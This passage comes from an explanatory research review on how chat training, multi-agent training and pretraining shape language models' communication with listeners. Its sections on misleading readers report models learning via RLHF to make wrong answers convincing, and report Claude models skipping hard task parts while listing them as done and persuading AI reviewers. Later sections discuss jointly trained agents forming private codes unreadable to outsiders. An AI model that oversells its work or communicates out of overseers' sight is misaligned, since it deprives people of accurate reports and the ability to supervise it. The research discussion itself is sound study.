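| Then DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Then PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

Supervised fine-tuning made little difference to agreement with people, though it may have improved it for acknowledgements. Preference training lowered agreement for all three acts, by about 40% on average. The researchers also trained another model, Mistral 7B, themselves and tested it at ten points during training. Its agreement showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training with DPO.

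Preference training had a less consistent effect on how often the models used these acts. Llama clarified slightly more often after PPO. In Mistral, DPO reduced follow-ups from 20% to 16% of messages but raised acknowledgements from 12% to 19% and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%. So preference training seems to have made the models worse at choosing when to use these acts, though it did not always make them use the acts less often.

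People asked follow-ups in 27.9% of messages, the pretrained model in 15.6%, and the DPO version of Llama in 11.2%. Of the 16.7-point gap between people and the DPO version, 12.3 points existed before any chat training, and fine-tuning added the other 4.4. A small pretrained model may be bad at conversation, which would make chat training look less important than it is in a stronger model. Even so, these figures fit a moderate version of the view, in which chat training makes an existing weakness worse.

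The preference data may explain how this happens. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset that the researchers used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The ratings may penalise replies that put off the answer. But the researchers counted questions of any kind, so weaker replies may just have happened to contain more of them.

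Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't ensure that it asks them at the right time. With a prompt asking for all three acts, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, far more than people did. Its agreement with people on when to ask follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but agreement on clarifications stayed at about zero. A prompt can make a model look attentive more easily than it can make the model attend to what it needs to know.

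### What happens in real chats

Crowd workers produced many of those conversations, and the models date from 2023. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of real people using OpenAI's models through WildChat and Bing Chat. It compares them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, hence the finding that models clarify a third as often. But the human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The tasks differ, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether models clarify too little. Other differences between models and human assistants are harder to dismiss. Users of the chat services corrected the assistant in 18% of their turns, against 3% when the assistant was a person. They asked about 16 times as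 many follow-up questions as the models did, while in MultiWOZ the ratio was 1.7. And 45% of the models' turns gave more than the user had asked for, compared with 5% of the human assistants' turns. Raters who judge one reply at a time would encourage such replies when the request is ambiguous.

The models also acknowledged too much, which seems to contradict the 2023 results, but the two studies defined acknowledgment differently. The 2023 study counted messages that only acknowledged, while the later one also counted openings that repeat the request, such as "I can help you write a story". A model can produce such an opening without understanding the request, so it is a good example of text that looks communicative.

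The researchers turned these findings into a test, Rifts, with about 1,700 opening messages from WildChat. A separate model had predicted whether each message would lead the user to ask for more, correct the assistant, clarify, or do none of these. The assistant should ask a suitable question in the first three cases and answer without one in the last. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini scored 23% on average, while random guessing would score 33%. They answered correctly without asking a question in 96% of the cases where none was needed, but asked a suitable question in only 2% of the cases where one was needed.

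The score is less bad than it sounds, because the four kinds of message are about equally common and a model that never asks gets about 25%. These models almost never asked. It is also debatable whether they always should have, since one of the messages that supposedly call for clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", which many people would just answer. The model that sorted the messages was only moderately better than chance at predicting what users would do next (0.61 on a scale where chance is 0.5). Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when a similar predictor signaled when to ask, but this partly measures agreement with how the researchers built the test.

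Shaikh and colleagues also point out that models tend to simply carry out instructions even without training to do so, probably because pretraining text contains many examples of it. The logs don't show how much of this tendency comes from pretraining and how much from chat training.

### Talking to the same partner again

People also adapt by saying less. *Talk Less, Interact Better* opens with a nurse and a patient who at first say "the medicine for my back pain in a small blue medicine bottle" and after a week just say "back meds". The long description would still work, but they drop it because both remember what it referred to.

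Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested whether models that handle both images and text do the same. In a repeated reference game, the speaker described one of four similar images, the listener picked one, and both learned whether the choice was right. Each image came up six times. They tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two open models as speakers, with GPT-4 as the listener, and compared the results with records of 54 games between people.

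People shortened their descriptions and settled on a subset of the words they had used before. When given only the rules of the game, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept adding new words. The two open models mostly repeated themselves. When the researchers added an instruction to give as much information as the listener needed and no more, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages somewhat but still changed the wording. The three stronger models behaved like people only after the researchers told them to shorten their messages each time, reuse earlier words, and keep the same message once it couldn't get shorter.

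GPT-4 did much better as a listener. It got more accurate as it saw people's increasingly abbreviated descriptions, at a rate close to that of human listeners. So it could use the history of the game to understand people's shorthand, but it did not use that history to shorten its own messages. This is evidence against the idea that chat models have no usable information about their partner, and fits better with the idea that training gave them no reason to act on that information.

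The experiment doesn't show which part of training is responsible, because it includes no version of these models with pretraining alone. A reward for being understood wouldn't necessarily help either. Long and short descriptions succeed equally often, so the speaker has a reason to shorten its descriptions only if length is penalized. OpenAI's 2017 agents also received a small penalty for each utterance.

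People complain that coding agents make nearly the opposite mistake and abbreviate too much. The two mistakes may be related, because in both cases the writing doesn't match what the reader has already seen. The speakers in the game wrote long descriptions for a partner who shared their history, while the coding agents use shorthand with readers who don't share theirs.

### Misleading a reader takes a different skill

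If raters judge by appearances, training might also teach models to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in models trained to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more accurate. They accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. For wrong answers about the stories, the rate rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

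This evidence is weaker than it seems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs in the code made the set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. The reward model never received the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. In about 87% of cases, the extract given to the model being trained was too short for it to work out the answer. When they ran the original set-up themselves, the model learned to give the same letter almost every time.

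When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting less accurate. With the shortened stories, the newer model learned very little, but it didn't get worse as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people. They found milder truncation in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

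The corrected experiment still supports part of the argument about raters, because the reward favoured persuasive arguments when the judge could not check them against the story, and correct ones when the judge could. The grader that had read the whole transcript had the opposite problem. Checking whether a report is true requires the source material, but a grader checking whether it is clear should have only what the reader will have, so it is hard for a single grader to do both at once.

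In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, that models seem to be improving faster at making their outputs look good than at making them good, especially when the work is hard to check. His observations come mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, he found that they often skipped the trickier parts and then listed everything they had done, sometimes with check marks. Their write-ups sometimes persuaded AI reviewers that unfinished work was finished. When he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. He suspects the cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He notes that he uses the models for unusually difficult and autonomous work. He also thought it about 70% likely that the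 problem in its present form would be much smaller within a year.

Overselling of this kind could well be evidence of a listener model, though it is easily mistaken for the lack of one. A model can reassure a reviewer more easily if it knows what the reviewer will check and what they will let pass. Sarkar and colleagues' imposters needed the same knowledge to deceive the crewmates. Greenblatt also reports that the models gave excuses to AI reviewers but responded readily when a human user merely hinted that something was missing, which suggests some sensitivity to who is reading. But a list of check marks may reassure almost anyone, so a model could learn to produce one without modelling any particular reader. Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to a mixture of habits that did well in training and doubts that it is a deliberate plan.

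The two faults also need different remedies. A model that writes clearly but leaves out its failures needs a reward for honesty, while one that reports them in terms nobody else can follow needs a better understanding of its reader.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Nothing about chat training requires a rater to stop after one turn. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by the conversation it leads to. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a goal, such as a document they want written, which the assistant can't see. For each possible reply, the two continue the conversation for a few turns, and the reply gets the average score of these continuations:

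$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\big].$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply, $h_j$ the conversation so far, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ the turns that follow. The score $R^*$ combines how well the final result meets the goal, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the code but assumes that the user wants lower-case text and common words removed. Another asks about these choices first. A model that rates helpfulness scores the code higher because it looks more complete. A correctness score gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong for this user and the question contains no code. If the scoring covers the next two or three turns, the question does much better than the code.

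The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards on the document task. Rewards that took later turns into account produced better documents and more efficient conversations than immediate rewards, even when the immediate reward had the same components. This is direct evidence for the point about single turns, although training and testing used the same kind of simulated user.

The results were similar with real people. In a study, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the model it started from, or the starting model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the starting model, and people spent 10.4% less time. People took longest with the prompted model, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same questions. The study had no assistant trained on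 immediate rewards, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from rewards that look ahead.

It is less clear whether the model learned when to ask. After training only on coding conversations, it was tested on ambiguous and clear questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The odds of its asking were 2.9 times as high for an ambiguous question as for a clear one, compared with 1.8 times before training and 4.0 times for GPT-4o, which rarely asked at all. So the main change was that the model asked more often overall, though it also got somewhat better at choosing when to ask.

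### Whether this is still chat training

CollabLLM trains a chat assistant, but it has much of what the other camp asks for. Information is asymmetric because the user knows the goal and the assistant doesn't. The reward also depends on what the user does next, since a confusing question gets a useless answer, which makes the final result worse.

It still falls short of multi-agent training in some respects. Only the assistant learns, while the simulated user is a fixed part of the environment, like the fixed listener in the formula for the best speaker. The assistant also puts much of its effort into finding out what the user knows, whereas agent A in the server example had to tell B something B didn't know. The user never has to act on the finished document, which the researchers instead score by its similarity to a reference text. Part of the reward is still a model's rating of how engaging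 the conversation was.

Whether a method is called chat training probably matters less than whether someone has to act on the message before the reward is given. The case against chat training is fairly strong for methods in which nobody has to act, at least for the small open models that researchers have been able to analyze closely. It is much weaker for methods like CollabLLM, in which a simulated user responds to the message first. Current chat assistants may have been trained with either kind of method, or both. Unlike a partner that is still learning, a fixed simulated user also can't develop a private code with the assistant.

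## The view that agents trained together learn a private code

A speaker that trains with a fixed listener can at worst pick up that listener's habits. When both agents learn, each adjusts to the other, and any set of signals they agree on earns the same reward, whether or not it is ordinary English. People who raise this objection can accept that training with a partner produces signals that carry information and guide action, but they doubt that anyone outside the pair will be able to read them.

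### Counting the codes

The four servers allowed 24 perfect codes. In general, $N$ items and $N$ words allow $N!$, because the first item can have any of the $N$ words, the second any of the remaining $N-1$, and so on. Ten items allow 3,628,800 perfect codes, all of which earn the same reward.

If two pairs train separately from scratch and then swap listeners, average success in cross-play falls from 100% to $1/N$, as it did with the servers. For ten items that is 10%, the same as guessing. About 37% of such swaps fail on every item.

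Agents don't even need to arrive at an orderly code. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, had one agent look at an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values. A second agent could not see the object and had to report two of the three attributes. The two exchanged one symbol each, twice. In every version of the game they reached 100% on the objects they had trained on, but they did much worse on new combinations of familiar attributes:

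| Symbols for the questioner and the answerer | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | 38.5% |
| 3 and 4, and the answerer forgets the first exchange | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, like a catalogue number. With three symbols for the questioner and twelve for the answerer, the agents had exactly enough for one per attribute and one per value, but they still used the same symbol to mean different things in different rounds. Only the tightest restrictions produced a code in which each question symbol stood for one attribute and each answer had a consistent meaning. There were only about 13 new objects, so the percentages are rough, but the differences between them are large.

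Even the orderly code is private, because it is one of many versions that work equally well. The questioner can assign its three symbols to the three attributes in 6 ways, and the answerer can assign its four symbols to the values of each attribute in 24 ways, which gives $6 \times 24^3 = 82{,}944$ versions. Restrictions of this kind make a code easier to extend to new objects, and probably easier for an outsider to learn, but they don't make the agents more likely to learn the version that the outsider already knows.

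### Signals that nobody reads

A private code works for the pair that shares it, but Lowe and colleagues showed that training can also produce signals that work for neither agent. In their experiments, agents announced their next actions to partners that almost entirely ignored the messages. An agent shows what they call positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or on what it does, and positive listening if some message from another agent changes how it behaves. Communication needs both, and most of the measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

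In those games, both agents saw a table of payoffs for each of them, and their interests overlapped only in part. The signalling appeared only when the payoffs changed from round to round. With fixed payoffs, the agents typically settled on a single action. The researchers measured signalling with speaker consistency,

$$\mathrm{SC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)},$$

where $m$ is an agent's message and $a$ is the same agent's next action. It is zero when the message says nothing about the action. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

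| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets random messages instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The third row is the most striking. Messages and actions share layers that have to sort situations by the action each one calls for, so the messages reflect that sorting even if the message output's own weights are random.

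To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. For each test game $i$, the observations stay fixed while the message varies, and the measure records how much the listener's action varies with it:

$$\mathrm{CIC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p_i(a,m)\,\log\frac{p_i(a,m)}{p_i(a)\,p_i(m)}, \qquad p_i(a,m) = \pi_L(a \mid o_i, m)\,\pi_S(m \mid o_i').$$

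Here $\pi_L$ is the listener's policy, $\pi_S$ is the speaker's, $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are their observations, and $T$ is the number of games. The formula resembles speaker consistency, but $a$ is now the other agent's action, and the measure is calculated within each game before being averaged. The order matters because the best reply to the same announcement differs from one payoff table to the next. If the speaker always announced its action truthfully and the listener always made the best reply, a measure that pooled all the games would show no relation between messages and replies.

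By this formula, a message with no effect scores 0. The published values instead have a minimum equal to the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, so the amount above that minimum measures the message's effect. That amount was 0.022 in games with two actions, 0.005 with four, and 0.000 with eight.

The formula can also miss the effect of A's messages on B. If agent A always names the failed server, only one message has any probability in a given game, so the measure is zero even if B always follows the message. Drawing the messages uniformly from all four possibilities fixes this, and a B that always obeys then scores $\log 4$, or two bits.

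The agents had little reason to listen, because both could see both payoff tables. When the researchers trained a separate network to predict what an agent would do, leaving out that agent's message barely reduced the network's accuracy. The games lacked the information asymmetry that the case for partner training depends on, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that have it and better evidence about measuring communication. Both measures are applied only to agents that trained together, so a pair with a private code would easily pass them.

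### Rewarding agents for speaking and listening

Eccles and colleagues, whose agents often failed to use their channel at all, turned the two properties into training bonuses. The speaker's bonus is

$$\lambda H(m) - \big(H(m \mid x) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

where $x$ is everything the speaker has seen and $H$ measures how unpredictable the message is. The speaker does well if its messages vary a lot overall but much less within any one situation. The target keeps some randomness in each situation, because rewarding informative messages directly trained badly. The listener's bonus is the difference between its action probabilities with the messages and without them, summed over actions.

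In the task of adding two digits, agents learned to communicate in none of 50 training runs without bonuses. They learned to in 88% of runs with the listening bonus, 98% with the signalling bonus, and all runs with both. In a harder game, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels, but only the other could reach it. The two bonuses together raised the share of successful runs from 28% to 94%.

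Neither bonus depends on what the messages mean, and many of the codes were poor. In a typical treasure run, the finder reported on the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the others. One of its five symbols meant treasure in that tunnel about 75% of the time. The partner acted on that symbol, reaching the tunnel in about 36 steps instead of 101 when the researchers replaced every message with it. But another pair could use a different symbol for the same tunnel.

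Lo, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, note that these bonuses need tuning for each task and do worse in environments with rich visual input. They instead train each agent to send messages that resemble those its teammates send at about the same time and differ from those in other episodes. Agents on one team then describe the same observation in similar ways. The team shares a language, but nothing in the training objective makes it understandable to outsiders.

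Language models trained together can develop their own conventions even though they already share English. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates in their Among Us game at the same time, the models sometimes learned to send blank lines on their turn to speak. They also learned to wait in the starting room, where they could witness the murder or vote out anybody who left. Staying there works as a signal only if every crewmate does it, so a newcomer who left to do something useful would look guilty.

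### Agents that start from English

The figure of 3,628,800 does not apply to models that both read English, because they start out sharing one of those codes. If only the speaker swaps two of its ten words, success falls from 100% to 80%, and the reward pushes the speaker to swap them back. The same happens if only the listener changes. A shared reward therefore helps to preserve English where it already works.

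Researchers nevertheless find language drift, in which an agent's words move away from their ordinary meaning during training on task reward. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) began with a network that had learned to write English captions for cartoon scenes. They then trained it to describe one of two similar scenes so that a second network, the listener, could pick it out. Both networks learned from whether the listener chose correctly. Afterwards, people took the listener's place, with a 50% chance of picking the right scene by guessing.

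| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only, no task reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then task reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and task reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen caption model, with a trained part that chooses among its captions | 83% | 86% |

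Four of the speakers combined English with the task reward, and people understood three of them less well than the caption model, which had never played the game. With 400 human judgements for each speaker, gaps of two or three points could be chance, but a fall from 78% to 62% could not. This is the strongest evidence here for the objection, although the networks were small and learned their English from captions for about 10,000 pictures.

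Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways the language goes wrong. In structural drift, it stops being grammatical, as in "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentences are fluent and true, but the partner gets more information from them than a person would. For example, one speaker said "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. People could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked correctly. The two networks had presumably learned to use the sentence to signal something else, such as the colour of the hat or how dark the picture was.

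To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every sentence was still correct human English. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, people identified the picture slightly more often than the trained listener did, 92% against 88%. When both agents could also adjust how they processed images, the trained listener reached 96% and people fell to 88%.

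The "Mike has a hat" example also suggests that drift should be worst when a sentence fits both pictures. Such a sentence succeeds half the time, so the agents lose nothing by giving it a private meaning and can gain a lot. *NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples consistent with this. Its small networks first learned English colour words from games between people, then trained together on picking one colour out of three. In the published examples, two speakers kept calling colours "green", "purple" and "red" when the alternatives looked quite different. When the alternatives were similar, one speaker changed from "olive" to "purple" for a colour that a person had called "sage", and the other changed from "olive" to "gray".

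Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the average colour for which the agents used each word and the average for people. On a scale where black and white are 100 apart, this distance grew from 15–20 before the joint training to 46–48 after it. Meanwhile, agents that could see the alternatives throughout training went from using about 13 different colour words to about 35, closer to the 49 that people used. Word counts alone would therefore have suggested that the agents' language was becoming more human.

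Language can also drift for reasons unrelated to the partner. Training on task reward changes the same weights that produce the language, and it corrects only the damage that makes the agents less successful. Sarkar and colleagues' models chose moves in the game by producing special action tokens. As training made those tokens more likely, they also began to appear in the discussions, where they weren't useful.

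### Drift in current language models

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study larger models that train alone and are rewarded only for correct final answers. They mention complaints about agents that write "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" to mean that only owners can merge. Their experiments examine the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Only the model itself reads that reasoning during training, so the speaker and listener are the same network and always change together.

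In each of five runs, they trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, once with reinforcement learning and once by imitating worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the answer. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, but for Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen answered about 61% of the problems correctly, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. This again fits the idea that a model's language drifts when it doesn't yet lead to reward, though three models on one dataset are weak evidence.

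Sullivan and Koller also ran something close to cross-play. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, on the same problems, followed each other's reasoning less well than the imitating models did. They conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. But the imitating models had all copied the same solutions, which would make them unusually easy for each other to read, so the comparison doesn't show that the reinforcement-trained models had become unreadable to each other.

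There may also be a positive reason for models to stop using ordinary English. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that a model loses information whenever it turns its internal state into words. If so, two models could gain by putting more information into a message than its words ordinarily convey. This argument is theoretical, and the models would have little to gain on a task as simple as restarting a server.

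### What the remedies prevent

The usual fix is to penalize the model for departing from the original model, as RLHF does. In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiment, this mostly fixed the broken grammar. The messages' log-probability under a separate language model, a measure of fluency, rose from −442 to about −12, close to the caption model's −9. But people still understood this speaker less well than they understood the plain caption model.

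The penalty does not distinguish a private agreement in good English from a change that makes messages clearer to everyone. Suppose the original model says "Mike has a hat" and "Mike is smiling" half the time each for either of two pictures, and both sentences are true of both pictures. The agents agree to use "hat" for the darker picture and "smiling" for the lighter one, which helps only the partner. Raising a sentence's probability from 50% to 100% adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the penalty before weighting by $\beta$. Always saying "circle" for the blue circle adds exactly the same amount, although it helps any English reader.

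A penalty also limits what the speaker can learn. Sullivan and Koller prove that for every limit on drift there is a looser limit that allows a higher reward. They define drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ describes what people would write in response to $x$. The best possible model always gives the most likely correct answer, so it gives no probability to mistakes that people sometimes make, and its drift is infinite. Sullivan and Koller count this as language drift, but a model that wrote perfect English and never made an arithmetic mistake would have the same problem. They also say that the proof doesn't show how much reward a practical limit would cost.

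Freezing the part of the model that writes gives more protection. Lazaridou and colleagues' most successful speaker left the caption model unchanged and learned only to choose among 20 of its captions, using an estimate of how a listener would respond to each. This prevents broken grammar and most changes of meaning, but it limits the speaker to captions the frozen model proposes. The researchers expect the method to do poorly with a general language model, whose proposals may not fit the task. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) suggests milder versions, such as freezing some layers or training only a small set of added weights.

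If the listener is frozen instead, the two agents can't change together. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions, then stopped its learning and used it only to reward speakers. People's success rose from 69% to 75% with the penalised speaker and from 81% to 86% with one of the caption choosers, but it fell from 71% to 68% with the speaker that practised captions alongside the game. The speaker can still exploit the listener's quirks. The chooser that reached 86% with people scored 93% with the frozen listener. A frozen listener also can't learn to understand better messages than the ones it was trained on.

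Training with many different partners makes such quirks less useful. Suppose a speaker meets ten listeners and can't tell them apart. Four read English, and each of the other six has its own random code for ten words. The English word for an item succeeds with 4.6 of them on average, against 1.9 for a word from one of the private codes. English does better, even though most of the listeners don't know it, because the private codes rarely agree with each other. But this works only if the partners' quirks differ. Ten copies of one model share the same quirks, and partners that keep learning together can settle on a code for the whole group, much as deployed agents that mostly read each other might develop a dialect. Training with many partners also takes more compute, and none of the experiments above included it.

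When a model trains with human partners, it succeeds only if a person understands it, so it learns with the kind of listener it is meant to address. The obstacle is the amount of human time this takes. Lowe and colleagues' agents trained for 250,000 episodes on games with as few as two actions. At ten seconds per episode, a person would need almost 700 hours for one training run. A pretrained model should need far fewer episodes, but its tasks also take longer. Training with people also would not stop a speaker from inventing evidence, as Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates did.

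People form private agreements too. Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from several speakers in each test session so that their human listeners could not get used to any one of them. Otherwise, someone who played long enough with one speaker might learn that "Mike has a hat" meant the darker picture. That would raise the score even though a new listener would still have to guess.

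## The view that the listener model comes from pretraining

Language models learn English in pretraining, before they train with a partner, and some researchers think they learn much of their listener model then too. People wrote most of the pretraining text for somebody to read, so a network that predicts it well may have to track what writers and readers know. If so, later training can select or suppress that ability but doesn't create it. This is a form of the elicitation thesis, the claim that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities a model already has.

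### What predicting text rewards

Suppose the pretraining text contains many maintenance notes. Half are for technicians who know the servers by number, and these say "server 3". The other half are for technicians who know only the layout of the rack, and these say "third from the top". A network that ignores the reader gives each phrase a probability of 50%, so whichever comes next costs it one bit of surprise. A network that works out the reader from earlier in the note avoids that cost. If $r$ is a possible reader, $c$ the text so far and $x$ the next token, the correct prediction is

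$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_r p(r \mid c)\; p(x \mid r, c).$$

Pretraining therefore rewards predictions that depend on the reader. But the network can make these predictions without modeling the reader. It might just learn that "third from the top" often follows the word "rack". It also learns from writers who misjudge their readers, because it is trained to predict what they wrote, whether or not that helped the reader.

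Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that networks trained on such text sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of people mentioned in the text. Andreas also argues that these representations affect what the network writes next, much as a person's state of mind affects what they say.

Andreas illustrates both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without saying who wrote them. A simple classifier given only the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. That is about the best possible accuracy. If the two sets are equally large and don't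 overlap, an ideal reader of five propositions would be right 97.9% of the time, because an author who believes everything sometimes draws all five from one set. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first type of author, 89% of its output matched that author's beliefs.

He also describes a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were positive, and setting that unit's value by hand made the network write positive or negative reviews.

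Both examples concern writers rather than the readers that a listener model represents. The encyclopedia's writers don't adapt their articles to an audience, so the network has nothing to learn about readers. Real writers do adapt to their readers, but these experiments don't show that networks learn this. Andreas describes the evidence as covering narrow slices of belief and intention.

### The octopus

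Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against learning meaning from text alone in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what someone intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text is given the expressions but not the intentions behind them, so they argue that it can't learn meaning.

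In their example, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the replies. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It can manage small talk, but when the islander is facing an angry bear and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

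One reply is that the octopus had too little text to learn from. Language models train on text containing a lot of advice about bears, and current chat assistants can answer the islander sensibly. This counts against some of the practical failures the example might suggest, but it doesn't refute the argument, since Bender and Koller could say that the model is repeating advice from people who knew what a bear was.

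In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) challenge the definition instead. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and a model could learn many of those relations from text.

Andreas replies that intentions leave traces in text. He did not tell his network who wrote each article, but it still recovered the type of author. Inferring someone else's intention is different from having one, and he agrees that the network as a whole is not an agent with communicative intent. But a listener model's main task is to infer what other people believe and want.

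The octopus argument applies to training on text alone, so it is weaker for a model that also trains on tasks with consequences. If agent A earns a reward only when the right server restarts, the reward carries information about something other than text, but very little. To let an English reader identify ten items, a speaker with no language would have to find the one correct way, out of 3,628,800, to match ten words to them. That takes about 22 bits, and a reward for success or failure supplies at most one bit per attempt. Matching 10,000 words takes about 118,000 bits, and in practice far more attempts than that, because nearly all the early ones fail.

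Andreas therefore proposes text pretraining as a scaffold for later training through interaction. Someone could accept the octopus argument and still think that a model learns most of what it knows about listeners in pretraining, leaving much less to learn from the reward.

### Selecting a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is a current statement of the general thesis. Its authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On their account, a pretrained model can simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. To illustrate what pretraining supplies, they gave a pretrained model a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continued the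 story with David writing a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only if Linda doesn't know about his ambition.

A strict version of the thesis treats fine-tuning as evidence about which character is speaking. If $h$ is a hypothesis about the character and $y$ is a training reply to the request $x$, then

$$p(h \mid x, y) \propto p(h \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, h).$$

This could explain how chat training suppresses a listener model without destroying it. Suppose the pretrained model gives a 20% probability to a character who responds to half of all ambiguous requests with a question, and 80% to one who does so only 5% of the time. Ten training examples in which the Assistant answers an ambiguous request without asking reduce the first character's probability to about 0.04%. The model could still simulate that character, and a suitable prompt might bring it back. The drop in well-timed grounding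 acts after preference training is consistent with this explanation, but also with others.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it tends to avoid. The model had to predict the rest of the message, including how the coin landed. It assigned 88% probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task and 1% to the other. Over many variants, the pretrained version typically gave each outcome about 50%. Fine-tuning had changed the model's predictions even when it wasn't speaking as the Assistant.

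The broader evidence on elicitation is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which most of the internal features of fine-tuned models already existed after pretraining; in one case, fewer than 1% were new. They also cite work in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining text. That result is mildly reassuring about private codes, although two agents don't need a cipher to give "Mike has a hat" a private meaning. Small pretrained models trained on difficult chess puzzles, however, seem to have learned the skill from scratch. Marks and colleagues call the question very poorly understood and expect elicitation to explain less as developers do more fine-tuning.

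### What a chat model represents about its user

More direct evidence would come from finding a model's representation of its user and showing that the model relies on it when writing. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a representation in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these attributes from LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal activations. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time.

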